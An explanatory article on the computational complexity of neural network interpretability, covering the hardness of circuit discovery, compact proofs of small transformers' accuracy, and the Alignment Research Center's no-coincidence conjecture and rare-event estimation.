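A short explanation may exist even if nobody can feasibly find it, as with the short programs that generate pseudorandom strings. Interpretability researchers usually look for a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour, which is a more modest goal than finding the shortest description of the whole model. The *n* neurons in a network have 2ⁿ subsets, so this search always ends, but it may take far too long.

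A search can be easy even when the number of candidates is huge. There are 10¹⁹⁶ ways to connect 100 towns with 99 roads, yet a computer can find the cheapest in a fraction of a second. Theorists usually show that a search is hard by proving that a fast method for it would also solve other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

### Questions about one decision

Suppose a bank's model uses 100 yes-or-no inputs to approve or reject loans, and it rejects an applicant. The applicant might ask four questions, which fall into different complexity classes:

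- Would changing at most five inputs get the loan approved? If the answer is yes, the five changes are quick to check, so the question is in NP.
- Do these ten inputs guarantee rejection, whatever the other 90 are? Here a "no" is quick to check, because one approved applicant with the same ten inputs settles it. Such questions are in coNP.
- Do any ten inputs guarantee rejection? Someone who proposes ten inputs still has to answer the previous question about them. Questions of this form are in a class called Σ₂ᵖ.
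- How many of the 2⁹⁰ ways of filling in the other inputs lead to approval? Counting questions like this are in #P.

The hardest problems in a class are "complete" for it, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves every case of a problem that is complete for any of these four classes.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard these questions are to answer for three kinds of model.

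| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most *k* inputs change the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do any *k* inputs guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the rest lead to "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

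A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. To change its answer by flipping as few inputs as possible, one can flip those that contribute most to the current answer. This method doesn't work for a network with hidden layers, where the effect of one input can depend on the others.

The results support the common view that trees and linear classifiers are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't rank trees against linear classifiers. The path through a decision tree always gives a set of inputs that guarantees the answer, but finding the smallest such set is NP-complete.

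These comparisons are relative to the model's size. A decision tree for the parity of 100 bits is too large for any method to read in full. A small network can compute the same function, and anyone who knows this can answer the minimum-change question at once, because changing any single input changes the output. A hardness result means that no fast method works for every network, but particular networks may still be easy.

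The minimum-change question is NP-complete even for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues showed that, by a finer measure of difficulty, the question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if an unproved conjecture holds and the weights have few digits. They don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability.

### Questions about a network's insides

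Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied similar questions about neurons inside a network. They define a circuit as a subset of the neurons together with the connections between them, unlike the Boolean circuits in proofs about circuit size. They considered multilayer perceptrons, which also make up the MLP blocks of transformers.

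| Task | For given inputs | For every possible input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a circuit of at most *k* neurons that gives the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose activations, copied from one run into others, reproduce the first run's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
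| Find at most *k* neurons that include at least one from every circuit that works by itself | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check that removing any *k* neurons from a certain group leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a circuit that works by itself and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | Polynomial time | Unknown |

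Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder, because even checking a proposed circuit can take too long. With 100 binary inputs, there are about 10³⁰ cases to check. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on test data but fails elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that researchers tested the circuit only on that data. The hardness result means that, in general, there is no fast way to extend the test to all inputs.

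### Finding friends by finding circuits

The proof that the first task in the table is NP-hard, in the paper's *Appendix* (2025), uses the problem of finding a group of mutual friends, such as Fortnow's 300 Facebook users. To turn this into a search for a circuit, we can build a neural network with four layers:

1. One input neuron, which we set to 1.
2. One neuron for each person, which copies the input.
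3. One neuron for each friendship, which outputs 1 only if the neurons for both friends output 1.
4. One output neuron, which outputs 1 only if at least 44,850 friendship neurons do. This is the number of pairs in a group of 300.

Facebook has far more than 44,850 friendships, so the whole network outputs 1. Suppose we want a circuit of at most 45,152 neurons that also outputs 1. It needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least 44,850 friendship neurons, which leaves at most 300 neurons for people. Each friendship neuron needs the neurons for both of its people, and 300 people can have 44,850 friendships only if they are all friends with one another. So the circuit exists exactly when such a group exists, and anyone who finds the circuit can read off the group's members.

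A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find groups of friends quickly. Finding such groups is an NP-complete problem, so a fast method for it could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

### Small circuits and approximate answers

The problem is hard even in shallow, simple networks. The friendship network has four layers and one input, and all its weights are 0 or 1. The problem also remains hard when we want a small circuit in a large network, because the size of the circuit we ask for depends only on the size of the group. Trying every set of ten neurons out of a million would mean testing about 3 × 10⁵³ sets.

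Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small. For example, to check whether any neurons in a group of 20 are jointly essential for a given output, one can remove each of the group's roughly one million subsets in turn, and the number of subsets doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the network. Theorists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient circuit is not fixed-parameter tractable, even if the network's depth, its weights and the circuit's size are all small. The proof assumes a conjecture called FPT ≠ W[1].

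Settling for a slightly larger circuit doesn't always help either. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a given percentage of the smallest size once that percentage is small enough. This theorem doesn't rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size, which might be good enough for a researcher.

### What a quick search can find

Binary search can quickly find a working circuit and one neuron it needs. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, the output is right at the start and wrong by the time none are left. Testing the halfway point shows which half of the sequence to search next, and repeating this finds a neuron whose removal changes the output from right to wrong. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests.

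The resulting circuit is only "quasi-minimal", because only one of its neurons is guaranteed to be necessary. In the worst case, the method stops after removing almost nothing. ACDC, a well-known method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, removes components one at a time when doing so barely affects the model's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

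Hadad, Katz and Bassan illustrate stronger standards with a toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). A network combines its components' outputs with XOR, and the result always equals the input *x*₂. One component outputs *x*₂, and two others both output *x*₁. A circuit with all three works because the two copies of *x*₁ cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both components that output *x*₁ leaves a smaller circuit that works. Someone who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that all three were necessary.

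### Proving that something is unnecessary

A single example can show that a component matters, but showing that it never matters requires ruling out every possible example. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies this asymmetry for a system's inputs rather than its neurons. Checking that a system can do without one input is coNP-complete, even if the system only chooses between two actions. If some combinations of inputs never occur, several different sets of inputs may each be enough, and finding one within a size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

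Simas tested a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 were necessary across all 4.3 billion possible images. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found two images that received different predictions even though, among those 15 blocks, they differed only in that one.

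The classifier was a decision tree in which each leaf covers a whole box of images, so this check could be done by comparing leaves instead of running the classifier 4.3 billion times. More generally, a known decomposition or symmetry can make such checks take only polynomial time, but somebody has to supply or find that structure.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues used neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove a statement about a network for every input in some region. They gave a verifier the full network and a candidate circuit. They then removed components from the circuit one at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier proved that the two outputs stayed close for all small changes to the given images.

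They compared this with the usual approach of testing a circuit on sample images. The table shows averages for four small vision models. A circuit counts as robust if it matches the model throughout the region around its images.

| Dataset | Time with samples | Robust with samples | Time with proofs | Components with samples | Components with proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 16.5 | 19.2 |
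| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s | 5.8 | 6.8 |

All the circuits found with proofs were robust and only slightly larger than those found without them. But the guarantee took thousands of times longer to obtain and covers only small regions around particular images.

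The researchers also looked for the smallest possible circuits. They searched for groups of up to three components whose removal breaks every circuit. Every working circuit must include at least one component from each group, so no working circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that does this. Finding that set is NP-complete, but modern solvers often handle it well. In some runs, the circuit found by removing components one at a time was exactly this size, so no smaller one exists. This argument requires that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, which the researchers ensured by requiring circuits to be robust to changes in the removed components as well as in the input.

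### Faster searches without guarantees

Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, so researchers use heuristics, methods that often work but come with no guarantee. Many measure how changing one component affects the output, which takes a lot of computation when an SAE has tens of thousands of features per layer. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which needs less computation. It records the model's activations on many texts and uses linear regression to predict later components from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most connections to zero.

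On 17 small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso got 3.16 connections wrong on average, compared with 2.98 for a leading method based on changing activations. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing connections. It took 16.3 seconds per circuit, compared with 49.1 for the other method.

The researchers also tried the method on Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion weights. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies, using data in which gender and profession were linked. They then selected important features at one layer and removed those that a person judged to be about gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 70.8% to 81.5%, while an older method called SHIFT reached 77.1%. Selecting the features took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting the time people spent interpreting them. The result is useful, but it required finding relevant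 features at one layer, not a complete circuit.

Regression can also link features that are correlated but don't influence each other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call the link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often appear in the same sentences. They acknowledge that their method lacks the guarantees of methods that search directly for a faithful circuit.

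Other heuristics have similar problems. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that the circuits from one popular method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts. A circuit can also score well but be misleading. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), if a model uses one mechanism for some examples of a task and another for the rest, existing methods may merge the two into a single faithful circuit. The paper proposes first grouping examples that the model seems to process similarly, then searching for circuits.

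### Are trained networks hard cases?

The hardness proofs use networks built for the purpose, such as the friendship network, and training might produce networks that are much easier to search. SAT is the NP-complete problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Programs for SAT routinely solve industrial problems with many thousands of variables, though they fail on some other formulas with a few hundred. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could use these programs by translating circuit searches for given inputs into SAT.

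They nevertheless think the evidence suggests that trained networks lack such convenient structure, because current heuristics often find circuits that are unfaithful, too large or inconsistent with one another. This is weak evidence, since a poor heuristic can fail on an easy problem. A simple search found provably smallest circuits in the small vision models, which is evidence the other way, but language models are far larger. Nobody knows whether finding good circuits in a typical language model is hard.

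If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them, but the result could be harder to interpret. As the *Appendix* notes, each circuit is a competing explanation, and even counting them is #P-complete.

### What stronger AI researchers could change

If P ≠ NP, no AI system can design a polynomial-time method that solves an NP-hard problem in every case. But AI systems could find better methods for the networks people actually train, and could take over work that people now do by hand, such as interpreting features.

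Most methods search from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes an early alternative, in which an agent is trained by reinforcement learning to remove connections from a model while preserving its behaviour. After training on 12 behaviours, the agent found circuits for new ones without a separate search for each. This spreads the computation used in training over many behaviours, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular circuit is faithful or as small as possible.

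AI researchers might also avoid some hard searches by designing networks, like the digit classifier, whose structure is known from the start. They don't yet know whether such networks could match the best language models.

Anyone can check whether an AI researcher's circuit matches the model on a given list of inputs by running both on each input and comparing the outputs. There is no equally quick way to check that the circuit matches the model on every possible input, or that no smaller circuit would work. To establish either claim, the researcher would have to supply a proof short enough to check, and such a proof may not exist.

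## A small transformer explained well enough to prove its accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how some very small transformers perform a simple task, then uses that explanation to prove a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs. The proofs are short enough to check, but they don't show that a circuit is as small as possible. Running a model on every input also proves its accuracy, but takes far more computation. We can therefore judge an explanation by how much computation it saves and how much accuracy the proof still guarantees.

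### The largest of four numbers

The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The model has one layer, a single attention head (which moves information between positions), no MLP block and only about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the copies answered 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

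The copies all work in much the same way. The head divides its attention among the four numbers, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number one lower would. If the input is 17, 42, 5, 30, nearly all the attention goes to 42. The head then copies what it attends to, which gives the output 42 the highest score. The order of the numbers barely matters, and neither does a direct path that carries the last number past the head. (Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.)

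The explanation "It attends to larger numbers and copies them" is partial, because the weights follow this rule only approximately. To prove anything from it, the researchers had to bound how much the deviations from the rule could lower the model's accuracy.

### Assuming the worst about everything else

Each proof consists of a mathematical argument and a record of running a program. The program calculates a percentage from the model's weights, and the argument shows that, for any weights, this percentage is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record.

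Researchers often test an explanation by removing the parts of the model that it leaves out and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. This test can't prove anything about inputs they haven't tried. The program instead assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". If the right answer still gets the highest score, the model must get that input right. Otherwise the program counts the input as wrong, even if the model answers it correctly.

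The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and needs no explanation of how the model works. A second proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Because of this, a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model's output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would if it filled all their places. The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and there are at most 64³, or about 262,000, of these. To cover the input 17, 42, 5, 30, it checks inputs made up of 42, 30 and 17, and others made up of 42, 30 and 5, always with 30 last. It assumes the worst possible order for the numbers before the last.

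The sub-cubic proof avoids checking all these combinations by using the fact that attention falls steeply as numbers get smaller. The largest number typically puts the right answer's score at least 7 ahead. With equal attention, a smaller number could typically favour a wrong answer by as much as 43. Because smaller numbers get less attention, this falls to about 13 for a number one below the largest and about 1 for a number three below. The program can therefore assume the worst case for all numbers well below the largest with little loss. It proves nothing about inputs in which another number is too close to the largest, about 7% of the total.

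| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The figure for brute force looks too high. It implies 8 million operations per input, but a model with 8,300 weights should need fewer than 100,000. Even with that correction, the cubic proof would be tens of thousands of times shorter than brute force.

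The averaging trick in the last row deals with parts of the model that cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises an answer's score by between 0 and 10, depending on the last number in the input, and another part lowers it by the same amount, so the total effect is zero. A program that considers each part separately has to allow for a rise of 0 and a fall of 10, although no input produces both. If the program first moves the average effect of one part into the other, most of this overestimated error disappears. The trick doubles the guaranteed accuracy for almost no extra computation.

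Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Some strategies guaranteed higher accuracy for models that followed the explanation more closely. But across strategies, the proofs that relied most on the explanation guaranteed lower accuracy, because they left out more detail.

The advantage over brute force grows with longer inputs. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is impossible in practice, but the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

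### Compounding structureless errors

The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is hundreds of times stronger than any other. A program can save computation by keeping only the main patterns in each matrix, but it then has to put an upper bound on the effect of what it leaves out. The four remainders look like random noise.

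In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, multiplying out the remainders shows that they change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. This is harmless because the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. Methods that skip some or all of the multiplication give much higher limits.

| How the program limits the error | Limit | Compared with the gap between neighbouring numbers |
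| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply out the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 times |
| Calculate the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 | 1.5 times |
| Calculate this for each matrix and multiply the results | 43 | 6 times |
| Work through the entries of each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 times |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 times |

With a limit of 2,732, the program can't rule out that the model attends more to 0 than to 63, so it guarantees nothing. The researchers reduced the limit to 5.67 by multiplying some of the matrices together first. Proofs of this type guaranteed an average accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 31.6% for the method that gave a limit of 97.

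The limits are so high because they allow each matrix to magnify the previous one's error as much as possible. In practice, errors that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel out. A proof has to show that they cancel, and the researchers could show this only by multiplying everything out. They call such errors "structureless". The name may not be entirely accurate, because random matrices with similar entries produced a smaller error, about 1.31 on average, so some unexplained structure probably remains.

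Additional layers can make the problem much worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a paper on extending these proofs to language models, limits the error after layer *l* by

ε_l ≤ K_l × ε_(l−1) + e_l,

where K_l is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input and e_l is the new error it adds. If every layer could double an error and added 0.01 of its own, the limit would be about 10 after 10 layers and 10 million after 30. The actual error might stay tiny throughout.

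Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers. A proof about a deep network would then have to carry out most of the network's computation or guarantee very little. They suggest researchers might instead settle for heuristic guarantees, which assume unexplained errors are typical rather than as bad as possible.

### Sums and rearrangements

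MLP blocks are harder to summarise than the head in this model. Any number of linear layers can be multiplied out into one, but not if there is a nonlinear step between them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer with 512 nonlinear neurons. It adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

The network represents each number by angles on a circle, using a few different frequencies *k*. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the neurons for one frequency together approximate the integral

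∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

taken over a full circle, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The result is largest when *c* is the correct answer.

In the main model, this approximation had an error of 3% to 5%, but the proof could only guarantee an error below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Some rectangles are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel, but the proof adds them up as if none cancelled. Yip and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to account for the cancellation. Their guarantee also covers only the approximation, not how often the model answers correctly.

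Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracies for networks with a layer of neurons in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Each network combines two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. In the simplest version of the explanation, each neuron corresponds to a pair of positions. The neuron is off whenever the combined rearrangement moves the object in the first position to the second. When it is on, it lowers the scores of answers that would make that move. The correct answer's score therefore falls the least.

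A network that followed this explanation exactly would give the correct answer the same lead for every input, so a single run finds that lead. The proof then sets an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from those of this ideal network. Wherever the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. This method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

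The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but only close to 0% for about half. By looking where the proof had failed, the researchers found that many of those networks differed from their explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs.

Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, which identifies groups of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike but leaves much of how the neurons work together unexplained. Using it, they could prove only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. Stander's team had supported the explanation with experiments that altered the network's internals. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that the explanation couldn't fit and got similar results, so the experiments were weak evidence for it.

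A poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation either, because whoever turned the explanation into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) still consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations, because the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. They say extending it to much larger models is an open problem.

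### Attempts with language models

So far, people have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe several layers. The proof treats each neuron as if it responded only to its strongest feature and counts the effect of the other features as error.

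The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They obtained useful limits on the error within a single MLP layer but not across the whole model. One reason is that a neuron's strongest feature accounted for only 30% of its input from features on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed activations almost as well as before. Better explanations might therefore reduce the errors considerably, but they don't expect their current method to give useful guarantees for whole models.

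Others have proved narrower statements about larger models:

- Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. This required removing a normalisation step from the model and replacing some attention heads with short programs, and the result covers only 1,280 prompts. Somani concludes that, at this scale, "we must build the object we can verify".
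- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces guarantees about mechanisms inside pretrained transformers, but only for small changes to a particular input.
- Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved limits on how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can differ from GPT-2 within small regions around test sentences.

Ladner and Althoff found that the limits rose in later layers. The largest errors they could actually produce also rose, so pessimistic proofs can't be the only cause of the increase. Their method examines each layer separately, so these limits don't include errors carried over from replacements in earlier layers. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced its limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would stay among the strongest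 throughout the region. This may partly reflect GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym.

None of these results guarantees the accuracy of a whole, unmodified language model.

### A one-line rule and a million facts

In the model that finds the largest number, some parts outside the main mechanism hardly affect the answers. Removing the effect of position on attention, for instance, changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. But a proof can't ignore these parts just because they are harmless in practice, so researchers have to use computation to check them or accept a lower guaranteed accuracy.

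The shorter proofs also need much more information than the one-sentence explanation contains. Gross and colleagues estimate that the sub-cubic proof leaves about 8,000 numbers unexplained, roughly as many as the model has weights. The program has to obtain these numbers from the weights. The explanation greatly reduces the work of checking the model, but it doesn't provide a much shorter complete description of it.

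The task is also unusually well suited to proof, because a one-line rule gives the correct answer to all 16.8 million inputs, and the proof can cover many of them together. No such rule exists for the model that gives a random number for each of a million customers, so defining the correct answers requires the full list. To guarantee 90% accuracy, a proof must cover at least 900,000 entries, since any entry left out might differ from the model's answer.

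If each question has only one wording, running the model on all million questions is enough for a proof. If there are too many wordings to test, the proof would need an explanation of how the model finds each number. If the model stored every number separately, leaving a tenth of them unexplained would lower the guaranteed accuracy by at most a tenth. But if the numbers shared weights, the unexplained tenth could, in the worst case, interfere with all the other answers and reduce the guaranteed accuracy to zero. A model that only has to find the largest of a few input numbers can't show which case is closer to the truth for language models, because its task doesn't require it to store facts like these.

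## The conjecture that surprising behaviour always has a checkable explanation

A proof about a model must assume the worst about whatever it leaves unexplained, so it can guarantee almost nothing about a deep network. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, is looking for explanations that support good estimates instead of proofs. People don't need to understand these explanations, because only a program reads them. The Center believes that such an explanation exists whenever a network does something too surprising to be chance.

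### From coincidences to circuits

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why his colleagues are often confident of statements nobody has proved, such as that all ten digits occur equally often in π. If 3s made up 11% of the digits, that would be an outrageous coincidence unless something caused it, and there is no sign of a cause. His no-coincidence principle is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

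The reason can be a heuristic argument, meaning a plausible calculation without rigorous justification, rather than a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians had a heuristic argument for this but could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) uses this example, then turns Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture about circuits.

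The circuits are reversible, which means that different inputs to a gate always give different outputs. A circuit with 3*n* wires therefore rearranges the strings of 3*n* bits. It has property P if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

Suppose *n* is 20, so the strings have 60 bits. About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit rearranged the strings at random, each of these inputs would have a chance of one in 2²⁰ of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should do so. The chance that none does is

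(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

or about one in 10^455,000.

With enough circuits, one might still have P by luck. The Center suggests random circuits with *n*² layers of *n* gates, each acting on three wires. For *n* = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits. If they all behaved like independent random rearrangements, the chance that any of them had P would be less than one in 10^385,000.

Yet some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns the final zeros into ones. The Center infers that any circuit with P has some special structure that accounts for it.

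### What the verifier must do

The conjecture is that there is a program V, called the verifier, that runs in polynomial time and takes two inputs, a circuit and an "advice string". It must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice string is the explanation. For the circuit that flips every bit, the string could record that each of the last *n* wires passes through exactly one flip, which V can check.

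V may also accept circuits that don't have P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* with no discernible pattern. The first *n* bits make no difference, so only 2ⁿ cases matter. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking P, so about 37% of such circuits have P by luck. V must accept those, but may be unable to distinguish them from the other 63%. It can accept all circuits of this kind, because they make up a tiny share of random circuits. An accepted explanation therefore gives a reason why a circuit might well have P, but doesn't prove that it does.

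The Center first considered circuits that output 1 for every input. That version was too easy, because a verifier could try a few random inputs without advice. The Center also proved a similar statement about random graphs with far more triangles than expected, but concluded that graphs were too simple to learn much from.

### Why the conjecture is hard to settle

Checking whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard. To see why, take any Boolean circuit *f* with *n* inputs, and build a reversible circuit that acts on three blocks of *n* bits, *x*, *y* and *z*. It changes nothing if *f*(*x*) = 1 and flips every bit of *z* otherwise. If *z* starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when *f*(*x*) = 1. The new circuit therefore has P exactly when *f* never outputs 1. (The Center's post accidentally states this last step the wrong way round.)

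If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every true statement of the form "*f* never outputs 1" would then have a short proof, which most theorists doubt. The conjecture is weaker because V only has to reject 99% of random circuits, so someone can consistently believe both the conjecture and NP ≠ coNP.

Refuting the conjecture would be a major result, because it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because a verifier that accepts only proofs of P would meet both conditions.

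The Center expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have P by luck. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that seems to work. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared, even though AI systems settled many older questions in the autumn of 2026.

Little direct evidence supports the conjecture. Researchers at the Center randomly generated small circuits with P and found that the structure responsible for P was obvious in each case, but this may not hold for large circuits. One of the researchers reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

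### What the answer would mean for neural networks

A trained language model predicts text far better than a network with random weights. The Center also considers this too surprising to be chance, and expects the model's structure to explain it. The Center says that if the conjecture were false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in this sense and change direction.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take a similar view in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They would take the conjecture being true as evidence that rare behaviours create detectable structure, and its being false as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models.

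The second inference is too strong. A verifier fails if it misses even one circuit with P at each large size, but the missed circuits might be extremely rare, and training might never produce anything like them. Even if the conjecture is true, a lot remains undecided, because it concerns one property of one kind of circuit and provides no method for finding the advice string.

### Random networks in place of circuits

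Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version of the conjecture for neural networks. The calculation for P treats a circuit's outputs for different inputs as unrelated, so they asked when the same is true of wide networks with random weights. The answer depends on the activation function σ, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies to its input. If the signals for two inputs have correlation *k* at one layer, their correlation at the next layer is

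C(*k*) = E[σ(*z*₁)σ(*z*₂)] / E[σ(*z*)²],

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are normally distributed with correlation *k*. As the network gets deeper, the correlation shrinks to zero exactly when σ is nonlinear and its average output is zero.

The common function ReLU fails this test because its output is never negative. Signals that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and deep networks respond to nearly all inputs in the same way. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output makes its average zero, and small correlations then shrink by about 27% per layer.

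Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture treats the following property as rare: none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose *n* numbers are all negative. Each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property. No verifier can accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks. This version is therefore probably false, though for an uninteresting reason. It could easily be repaired by making the property concern only half of the output numbers, which would lower its probability to about e^(−2^(*n*/2)).

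Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge a more serious limitation. They prove only that the outputs' dependence on one another shrinks polynomially as the network gets wider, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### Explanations as large as the model

The Center has since focused on the more practical goal of estimating a model's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. This would be most useful for rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million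 runs in total.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls its general claim the matching sampling principle. The claim is that for any type of network, there should be an estimation algorithm that takes the weights and an explanation, and does as well as sampling in about the same time. For example, if the algorithm is allowed as much time as 10,000 runs of the model, its average squared error should be no larger than that of an average over 10,000 random inputs.

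Someone could write an explanation that simply states the answer. To prevent this, the principle requires a single explanation to work for many questions about the model, chosen at random after the explanation is written.

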